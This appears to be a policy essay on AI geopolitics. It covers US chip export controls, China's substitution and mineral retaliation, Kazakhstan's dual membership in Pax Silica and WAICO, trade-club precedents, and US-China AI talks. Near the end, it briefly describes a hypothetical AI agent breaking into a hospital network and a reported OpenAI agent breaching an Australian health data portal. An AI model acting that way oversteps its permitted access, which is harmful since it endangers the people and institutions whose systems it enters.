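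They also have a good argument for having tiers at all. The United States put controls on Gulf and Central Asian countries in 2023, partly to stop chips reaching China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. A government that adds countries only after smuggling appears there will always be late. The November 2026 list has this weakness, although BIS can add more countries. The Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

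The list's exemption for American companies is harder to defend as a reward for compliance. A Malaysian company with perfect records still needs a licence because of its nationality. Washington can argue that an American parent company is easier to punish. That is a fair reason for closer checks on foreign companies, but the exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. Israeli chip designers have a similar complaint. Holland & Knight reports that they cannot qualify as "authorized" designers under the November rule because of where they are based, even though Israel was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration.

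Iverson anticipates a broader objection, that tiers are "neocolonial bullying" by rich countries. He replies that countries won't stop free-riding unless someone applies pressure, and that the second tier gains the most because it gets large reductions in climate damage for less effort. O'Keefe would answer the objection by letting poorer states help design the benefits they receive. Trager and colleagues would answer it by giving states without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board.

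Iverson's defence depends on the first tier doing the most work. The Diffusion Rule instead gave the top tier almost unrestricted access and placed most of the conditions on the countries below it. An AI coalition could make a stronger claim to fairness if the United States first let outsiders inspect how it regulates its own developers. The certificates Trager and colleagues propose would require this, but no American-led coalition does.

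## How excluded states respond

A state that a coalition shuts out, or admits only on poor terms, can make its own substitutes, retaliate, deal with both sides or found a rival group. China has made substitutes, retaliated and founded a group. Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a state dealing with both sides.

### Substitution

An export control can help the excluded country's own suppliers, because it removes the competitor that their customers preferred. A Chinese chip plant has little reason to risk its production on an untested local etching machine when it can buy a proven one from Applied Materials. Once an export control blocks that purchase, the local toolmaker gets the order, and its engineers learn what goes wrong when the machine runs all day. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines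 from Chinese suppliers.

Huawei planned to release its Ascend 950 chip in 2026. By the company's own figures, the chip can do 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter as many as the B200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems uses 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that this system had 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia system but used 3.9 times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, and Huawei's system needs about five times as many as Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei hoped to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Even with that growth, Huawei's output would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

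Whether the gap narrows may depend on memory. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei could fall further behind by 2028 assumes that Huawei gets no foreign high-bandwidth memory. Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses memory it designed itself. If Chinese plants can make that memory in large numbers, the forecast is too pessimistic, but a working design doesn't show that they can.

The gap is widest in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

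Chinese AI developers lose time, as well as using more electricity, when they replace foreign chips with domestic ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

### Retaliation through minerals

China can also withhold materials that coalition members need. An exporter of a controlled mineral must apply for a licence and name the final user. Officials can refuse the licence or take months to answer, which hurts the buyer without a formal ban.

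| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists about 140 more companies | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| April 2025 | Announces sweeping tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths two days later |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies | Adds five rare earths and claims control over some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
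| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban |

The export licences that China began requiring in April 2025 had the quickest effect. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of rare-earth magnets. After talks in London in June, China sped up its licence approvals and the United States lifted new restrictions on chip design software. China's retaliation therefore got an export control removed, which its complaints about the rules had not done.

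China left the April licences in force when it suspended the later measures. Its suspension of the October controls was due to end on 10 November 2026, and its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban on 27 November. The United States has extended its part of the deal, the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries, until 10 January 2027. It would have had little reason to do so if China had let its controls return, so the truce has probably survived, though only for another two months.

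Using this leverage weakens it, because an export ban raises prices and makes new plants elsewhere easier to finance. Gallium is easier to replace than rare earths. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year. The mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans a plant in Kazakhstan that would make 15 tonnes a year, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A couple of such plants could cover American demand. Replacing China's rare earths would take far more mines and refineries, so its hold on them should last longer.

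### Nexperia and pressure on one member

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances, shows how China can put pressure on a single coalition member. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the American Entity List since December 2024, so the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries brought Nexperia under American restrictions too. A day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's main decisions, saying the company's chief executive was moving technology and money out of Europe. The government denied acting for Washington, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption.

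Days later, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its production to China for packaging, so the ban stopped finished chips worth a few cents each from reaching carmakers. Honda halted a plant in Mexico, and German manufacturers warned of stoppages. Beijing began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

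China had chosen a dispute in which the Netherlands stood alone. Companies in Germany, Japan and Mexico bore much of the cost, so they had good reason to want the Dutch to settle. The coalition behind the chip controls had no arrangement for sharing such losses or finding replacement chips. But Beijing got only part of what it wanted, because a Dutch court had separately removed the chief executive, and suspending the government's order did not reinstate him. Carmakers also learned that they needed a second supplier.

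### Kazakhstan's double membership

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads.

Kazakhstan wanted investment, technology and access to partners' markets from Pax Silica. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) sets out a plan to make battery and semiconductor components rather than export only raw materials. In return, the country offered minerals, energy and its position between Europe and Asia. Its strongest asset is uranium for the nuclear plants that could power data centres. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor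 operators. A tungsten mine and refinery with American backing are planned.

Kazakhstan wanted WAICO to give it training and a part in writing the rules. Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the government published the draft agreement for comment and saw no harmful consequences in signing. The government expected to exchange good practice and narrow the technological gap with richer countries. In return, Kazakhstan gave the new body a respected founder from outside China's circle of close allies. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says President Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the opening of the Shanghai conference and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. He said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial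 intelligence".

Kazakhstan has kept up ties with several powers for decades under what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy. In *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, Kukeyeva argues that the policy became more active after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Kazakhstan now tries to depend less on any one power and to use its seats in international forums for economic gain. She traces six sets of ties, including those with Russia, China, Europe, the United States and the Gulf.

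Joining many groups doesn't by itself reduce dependence. ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, points out that China still dominates Central Asia's digital networks through its investments, whatever agreements the region's governments have signed with others. Kazakhstan may therefore still rely heavily on Chinese equipment even if its diplomacy is well balanced.

### When a state can refuse to choose

Kazakhstan's memberships in Pax Silica and WAICO have not clashed because neither requires much yet. The Pax Silica Declaration isn't binding, and Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no duty to share data, provide computing power or buy from particular suppliers. The State Department's draft letter against joining "duplicative initiatives" would have created a formal conflict, but IntelliNews (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both reacted to it with scorn. Uzbekistan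 has signed only the Chinese-led WAICO agreement but also wants closer AI ties with the United States.

Kazakhstan also sells minerals that buyers cannot easily replace, and most of them reveal no sensitive technology. When asked at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 about countries with close ties to China, Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and contrasted minerals with chip manufacturing. China might learn something useful about American technology from a partner's data centre, but not from its uranium mine.

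In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) similarly argues that the two groups recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain" and so need not compete for the same commitment. This describes Kazakhstan's minerals well but is less convincing for technical standards and digital infrastructure, which both groups want to influence.

A state can no longer deal with both sides when the contract for one benefit rules out the other. Suppose a country earns $400 million a year from a data centre with American chips and saves $50 million by using Chinese network equipment. If the chip licence forbids the Chinese equipment, the country will give up the $50 million saving to keep the $400 million. Mineral contracts can have the same effect. If a buyer contracts for a plant's entire output, the owner has nothing to sell to the other side until the contract ends. Mitsubishi of Japan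 has a long-term agreement for gallium from the planned Kazakh plant. If the agreement covers all 15 tonnes, it will shut out Chinese buyers.

Kazakhstan may have to choose between American chips and Chinese equipment. SuperX, a Singapore-based company, has proposed a one-gigawatt computing centre there. If the centre used Nvidia chips, it would need American licences, and Washington could require Kazakhstan to remove Chinese equipment in return.

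In the United Arab Emirates, G42 had to remove its Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested, and the country signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026. It still belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, but membership does not involve installing foreign hardware in its data centres. Qatar's position is less clear. kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names it among the states that signed the WAICO agreement, which would put it in both WAICO and Pax Silica, but RUSI and Reuters count only Kazakhstan in both.

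Indonesia joined WAICO as a founder and has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but it still cooperates with the United States. In a July 2025 trade deal, it said it would lift restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States, and it is due to take part in the second phase of Pax Pass, the American cargo scheme. This hedging has not protected it from American controls. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia to the list of countries that need chip licences. BIS also added Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, so Indonesia was probably not being punished for joining WAICO or staying out of Pax Silica.

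### From proposal to founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the annual AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

The agreement creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The draft Kazakhstan published limits WAICO's work to civilian uses. The RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence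 Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

WAICO is open to every state, whatever its values or type of government. Guey and colleagues see this as a response to clubs such as the G7, whose members describe themselves as democracies with shared principles.

How WAICO will operate is less clear. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that it has set up a secretariat in Shanghai. The Chinese ministry's account of the signing mentions no governing council, voting rule or budget. A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues identified who would pay and who would decide as open questions. If China pays most of the costs, as the sponsor of a new organisation often does, poorer members will save money but have less say.

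The organisation is also less established than its list of founders suggests. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and was still working to get WAICO up and running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Russia followed within two weeks, when its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, according to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

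At a November meeting in Beijing, Iran proposed that WAICO create a department for AI ethics and argued that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the technological gap between countries. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the meeting as WAICO's first summit, but with so few ratifications, it may have been closer to a planning session.

### How many members WAICO has

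Published counts of WAICO's members range from 28 to 38, mostly because they refer to different dates. Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more had signed by the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. One more had joined by August, bringing the total to 38, and Guo gave the same figure in November.

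The lower figure of 28 comes from a Brussels news service report, which the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az repeated. It is probably the July total without China. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) names six founders and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which also makes 28 if China isn't one of the 12.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union has signed up to WAICO. WAICO has more signatories than Pax Silica, but without these countries it controls fewer of the chokepoints.

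### Open models and training places

China's most valuable offer to developing countries is its open-weight models. The Next Web, citing figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. The periods may not match exactly. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, but Qwen's lead is too large for that to explain all of it.

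American export controls cannot easily restrict access to open-weight models. A hospital in Tanzania can download one, adapt it to Kiswahili and run it on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch it off. That independence became easier to promote after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The hospital gives up some capability, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

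The models are a poor reason to join WAICO, however, because anyone can download them. A developer in Tanzania could get the same Qwen model before and after her government signed. The models spread Chinese technology and goodwill, and may make Chinese technical standards more familiar, but members get no more access to them than anyone else. The Times of Central Asia reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. If it reserved those models for WAICO's members, it would create the kind of club good the organisation now lacks, but this would reduce the openness that Xi has promoted.

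Training places are easier to reserve, since each can go to only one person. According to state media, China has promised 5,000 to developing countries, though nobody has independently confirmed the figure. If they were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get about 135. That could matter to the digital ministry of a small country such as Togo, but it would do little for Brazil.

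In October 2026 Guo argued that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI on its own, the Serbian newspaper Kurir reported in *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje*. Training and free models help build that capacity, but they don't supply the chips, and China has few to spare.

### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization

China had already built support for these ideas in other groups. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, three weeks before Li's proposal. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, respect for each state's right to regulate, and wider access to the technology for poorer countries. On Guey and colleagues' index, the statement leans as far towards sovereignty and development as the WAICO plan does.

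The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group whose members include China, Russia, India and Kazakhstan, adopted similar language that September. Its leaders called for AI that is "open, inclusive, beneficial for all" and took note of Alem.AI, Kazakhstan's international AI centre, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

A state's agreement with a text doesn't predict which coalition it will join. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, but it signed the Pax Silica Declaration and stayed out of WAICO. India can support a larger role for developing countries without wanting China to run the organisation that provides it.

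### Did exclusion cause these responses?

Chinese officials criticize exclusion. Xi warned at the Shanghai conference against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive American companies of markets. Much of this is plausible, but Beijing also restricts mineral exports and has limited Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, so it objects to exclusion by the United States more than to exclusion in general.

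American officials reply that the controls are aimed at China's military and that Beijing set out to replace foreign technology long before the controls began. They also reject China's alternative. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

The dates support the American account that China's push for substitution began before the controls. China set up a state chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of the following year set targets for self-sufficiency. Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip in 2019, three years before the main chip controls. The dates can't show what would have happened without the controls, and the behavior of Chinese buyers is more useful evidence. They had no obligation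 to buy worse domestic machines, and for years they mostly didn't. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen since 2021, which suggests that the controls brought them customers the earlier policies had not, although Beijing's purchasing rules account for some of the increase.

Comparing types of chipmaking equipment could separate the effect of export controls from that of subsidies and long-standing plans. If controls drove Chinese suppliers' gains, those gains should be largest in equipment that foreign companies could no longer sell and smaller in equipment that stayed freely available. Similar gains in both would point to the subsidies and plans. Lithography complicates the comparison because the most tightly controlled machines are also the hardest to copy.

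Another test is what happens when the pressure eases. When the United States allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing held back Chinese buyers and kept supporting Huawei. Relaxing the controls therefore probably won't end China's drive for substitutes, whatever started it. By contrast, China imposed several of its mineral controls within days of an American measure, and suspended the later ones when Washington suspended its own. That is strong evidence of retaliation, although the licence requirements of April 2025 were a response to tariffs and had nothing to do with AI. China had also restricted rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, so it already knew how to use such controls.

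Pax Silica cannot have caused WAICO, because Li proposed the organisation almost five months before Pax Silica began. WAICO's ideas go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The chip controls were already a year old by then, so they are a more likely influence, but China had wanted a larger part in writing international rules for much longer. American pressure may have done more to speed up WAICO's creation than to prompt it. In June 2026, as Pax Silica was expanding, China's international broadcaster reported that the government was accelerating its preparations (CGTN, 2026).

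The list of signatories gives only weak evidence about their motives. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela were all under American sanctions or arms embargoes when they signed, so they had little access to lose. Brazil, Indonesia, Serbia and Vietnam still had a good deal of access. None of these nine countries was in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, as one would expect if exclusion pushed states towards China. But about nine-tenths of the world's countries were also outside the top tier, and most of them have not joined WAICO.

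## Whether clubs widen or entrench division

A club that penalises outsiders can draw them in or push them to organise against it. Trade economists have argued about which is more likely since the early 1990s, when governments were forming regional trade blocs while worldwide talks dragged on. Their evidence is much better than anything yet available on AI.

### Building blocks or stumbling blocks

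In *The World Trading System at Risk* (1991), the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional blocs would be building blocks or stumbling blocks for worldwide free trade. A bloc might keep admitting members until it covered the world, or its members might be content with what they had and unwilling to open up further.

Richard Baldwin's *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993) makes the best-known case that clubs tend to grow. In the late 1980s the European Community was removing barriers among its members. A German truck maker could then sell more cheaply in France, while its Swedish competitor faced the old costs and lost orders. This gave the Swedish company a reason to press its government to join. Once Sweden joined, exporters in the remaining countries were at a disadvantage there too, which put more pressure on their governments. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995. The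 end of the Cold War also contributed by making membership easier for neutral states. Norwegian voters rejected membership despite the same trade pressure.

The opposite argument is that companies inside a club benefit from the exclusion of outsiders and so have reason to resist expansion. Suppose the United States charges a 15 percent tariff on shirts but exempts Mexican ones. A Mexican shirtmaker would lose its advantage over a Bangladeshi competitor if the United States cut the tariff for everyone, so it lobbies against the cut. Similarly, American cloud companies in Malaysia can receive advanced chips without the licence that a local competitor needs, so they have little reason to ask for a wider exemption. Outsiders who see no prospect of equal treatment may then form their own bloc.

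Later studies found evidence for both arguments. Baldwin and Dany Jaimovich (2012) found that a country is more likely to sign a trade agreement when a partner's deals with others threaten its exports. But Nuno Limão (2006) found that in the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, the United States cut its tariffs less on goods it already imported duty-free from preferred partners than on similar goods. By contrast, Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008) found that when ten Latin American countries cut a tariff for a partner, they tended to cut it for outsiders as well, except in customs unions, whose members have to agree on a common tariff.

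That exception is hard to apply to an AI coalition. The Latin American countries could open up to outsiders because each was free to act alone. In a coalition that restricts access to chips, a member that loosens the restrictions on its own is defecting, so the members have to loosen them together, and any of them can object.

### The GATT and its codes

The GATT grew from 23 members to near-universal membership, but most developing countries stayed out of the stricter codes that governments negotiated in the 1970s. These nine codes, on subjects such as subsidies and product standards, bound only the states that signed them. When the members created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they made five of the codes binding on all members. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT as they joined the new organisation, so a state that refused the new terms would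 have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

The code on government purchasing remained a small club. China applied to join it in 2007, and the members have repeatedly asked China for a better offer.

The founders' main rivals joined late. Poland, Romania and Hungary joined the GATT under communist governments, but the Soviet Union never did and traded mostly within its own bloc. China joined the WTO in 2001 after 15 years of talks, and Russia in 2012 after 19. By then both wanted access to foreign markets enough to change their laws to get it.

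A new member of a trade club such as the GATT usually makes the others richer, because they can sell more to it. Members of a chip club could also sell more by admitting a rival, but the rival might use the chips for its armed forces. They would have to weigh that risk against the sales, which the GATT's members seldom had to do.

### The Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1987 to ban imports of ozone-damaging chemicals from states that did not join, and later banned exports to them. A state that complied fully could avoid the restrictions without joining, so a government that disliked the treaty for political reasons still had a reason to obey it.

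The threat alone did not bring in China and India, which wanted help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Companies could replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job, and the largest producers expected to sell the replacements. But no harmless substitute offers the commercial and military advantages of a frontier model. Goods containing the banned chemicals were also easier to spot at a border than goods designed with a banned model would be.

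### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and seven supplier states began meeting the next year to limit exports that could help others do the same. In 1992 the group, which now has 48 members, agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, which India refused to do.

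In September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones and continue its pause on testing. These were real concessions, but India kept its weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted India as a partner and a customer, and lobbied hard until Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other doubters dropped their objections.

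India applied for full membership in 2016. China has opposed it, arguing that members should belong to the treaty, and because the group decides by consensus, China's objection is enough to keep India out. India had already got most of the benefit through a powerful sponsor, but a powerful rival kept it from getting a seat. Pakistan, which had no such sponsor for a waiver, turned to China for reactors.

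An AI coalition could learn from the group about favouritism, but the group's goods are easier to control than chips. Few companies build reactors and few customers want them, whereas chipmakers sell to thousands of companies, most of which have no connection to weapons.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In June 2000 the task force released a list of 15 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands, that it judged uncooperative under 25 published criteria. In response, banks began to check customers from those places more closely.

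Russia passed new laws, got off the list in October 2002 and became a member in June 2003. China joined in 2007. Rich democracies had written the list, and it led to a body that included both of their main rivals. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed states criminalised terrorist financing faster than others, and attributed much of this to how banks reacted. But some governments have changed their laws without catching many more launderers. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine.

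The Financial Action Task Force's lists work because almost every large bank needs dollars and American partners, but countries outside an AI club already have some alternative in Chinese chips and open-weight models. The task force also asks governments to stop crimes that most of them oppose anyway, whereas an AI club might ask them to give up a military advantage.

### Five conditions for widening

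Four well-known cases with many causes cannot establish a general law. They do suggest five conditions that would make an AI club more likely to widen, each of which an outsider could check:

- Entry is open, with published rules that no member can set aside over an unrelated quarrel.
- A rival can meet the conditions by changing its conduct, as Russia did to get off the money-laundering list.
- The benefit grows as more states join, as market access did in the GATT.
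- Outsiders have no other supplier of a comparable benefit.
- Members want something besides a weaker outsider, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did.

Hovi and colleagues built the first three conditions into their simulations and found that growth still depended on large benefits. The table applies all five conditions to the AI coalitions of late 2026.

| Condition | Allied chip controls | Pax Silica | WAICO | Network of AI safety institutes |
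|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | No published way in | No published criteria | Yes, for every state | Limited, partly by shared values |
| A rival can meet the conditions | No conduct would end the controls on China | China could accept the text but hardly its aim | The United States could sign | China could run the same tests |
| Benefit grows with membership | Controls get tighter, but every new member loses sales | Somewhat, with more suppliers | Mixed | Yes, with more testers and languages |
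| No competing supplier | Less true each year | No | No | Largely true of joint tests |
| Purpose besides weakening the outsider | Little | Partly, since members also want investment | Partly, since poorer members want training | Mostly |

Adding members to WAICO would affect its benefits differently, because a common technical standard becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, while training places must be divided among members. China has promised 5,000 places over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO*. Split equally, that is about 27 a year for each country, and doubling the membership would halve each share unless China paid for more places.

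More allies may join the chip controls, but China is very unlikely to, because the controls are meant to keep chips from China. Safety testing has the best prospects of including China. Chinese institutes could help find the grading errors that the network's members missed in other languages, and this wouldn't require sending them chips. The obstacle is political, since the US government says it takes part in the network partly to counter authoritarian influence.

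### China's invitations

In November 2026 China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China would welcome other countries, including the United States, into WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports his argument that the two powers can both compete and cooperate. Beijing has also invited the European Commission, which told experts from the member states about the offer, according to a Brussels report carried by Zerkalo.az. Neither Washington nor Brussels appears to have accepted by the end of November.

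WAICO thus meets the condition of open entry better than any American-led group, and Washington is not known to have invited China into Pax Silica. But an invitation shows little openness when the host expects a refusal, and the United States would be joining a Shanghai-based organisation under an agreement it had no part in drafting. China would show more openness by offering to renegotiate part of that agreement, or by giving newcomers enough votes to block a technical standard.

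The offer is harder for the EU to dismiss. The Commission has already signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so if the EU accepted, it would be doing what Kazakhstan has done, but with far more economic weight. It could ask to observe first and learn how WAICO makes decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made this somewhat easier for European governments to justify. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the conference where China announced the organisation, called it a "natural development" and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

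### The US–China dialogue

The most important contacts across the divide have taken place outside both groups. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to a separate channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical sentences the two governments published about this. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it.

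They did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. These details would matter if, for example, an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network by mistake and shut it down. The company would first have to tell its own government. Officials in Beijing would then have to decide the case was serious enough to report and find someone in Washington who understood it. The Americans would have to believe it was an accident.

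Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

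Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the exchange of testing methods Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November would cover advanced models before their release. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the quotation fits what other outlets reported. The exchange, if it happens, would be the first part of the dialogue to overlap with the work of the safety institutes.

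Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. China's state news agency gave a looser version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

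The two accounts differ greatly. A human is "involved" even if an officer approves a whole campaign in the morning and software picks the targets all day. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI. Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report of the interview.

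The dialogue has at least survived some pressure. Washington tightened its rules on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still discussed AI. Rivals can evidently talk about accidents while one of them restricts the other's access to chips. But a channel between two governments leaves out everyone else who might be harmed. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, and the September agreement would not have required anyone to warn Canberra.

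### What the Shenzhen meetings produced

China hosted the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. APEC is unusual in having the United States, China and Taiwan all as full members. These three matter most to the supply of AI chips or the demand for them, and they already meet there every year.

The APEC leaders agreed on very little. Their text, the Shenzhen Outlook (APEC, 2026), describes APEC's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building". On AI, the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion, including a five-year AI initiative that runs to 2030, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They also encouraged members to deal with the deliberate misuse of new technologies, as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*,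 and endorsed a statement on technology and jobs.

Chinese accounts gave this more weight. Chen Xu, who chaired the officials' talks, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*). City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) described the text as a four-year roadmap that covered AI governance. The drafting suggests weaker agreement. Taiwan's delegation said members were still arguing the night before about concepts and words, including "AI" and "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation added that the dispute was not just between Washington and Beijing, and that APEC often negotiates until the last minute.

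APEC cannot agree on what to call the technology, so it will not write rules for it soon. It is still useful because officials from all three places attend and can work on a narrow technical subject, such as how to report AI-enabled fraud, without anyone having to recognise or join anything.

### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The United Nations offers a venue open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views, and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year. Neither body can make rules. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

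The panel has no more than two members from any country, and they serve as individuals. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Many American allies voted in favour, so membership in an American-led club has not stopped governments from supporting the universal body. Two Americans and two Chinese researchers sit on the panel, even though the United States opposed the appointments.

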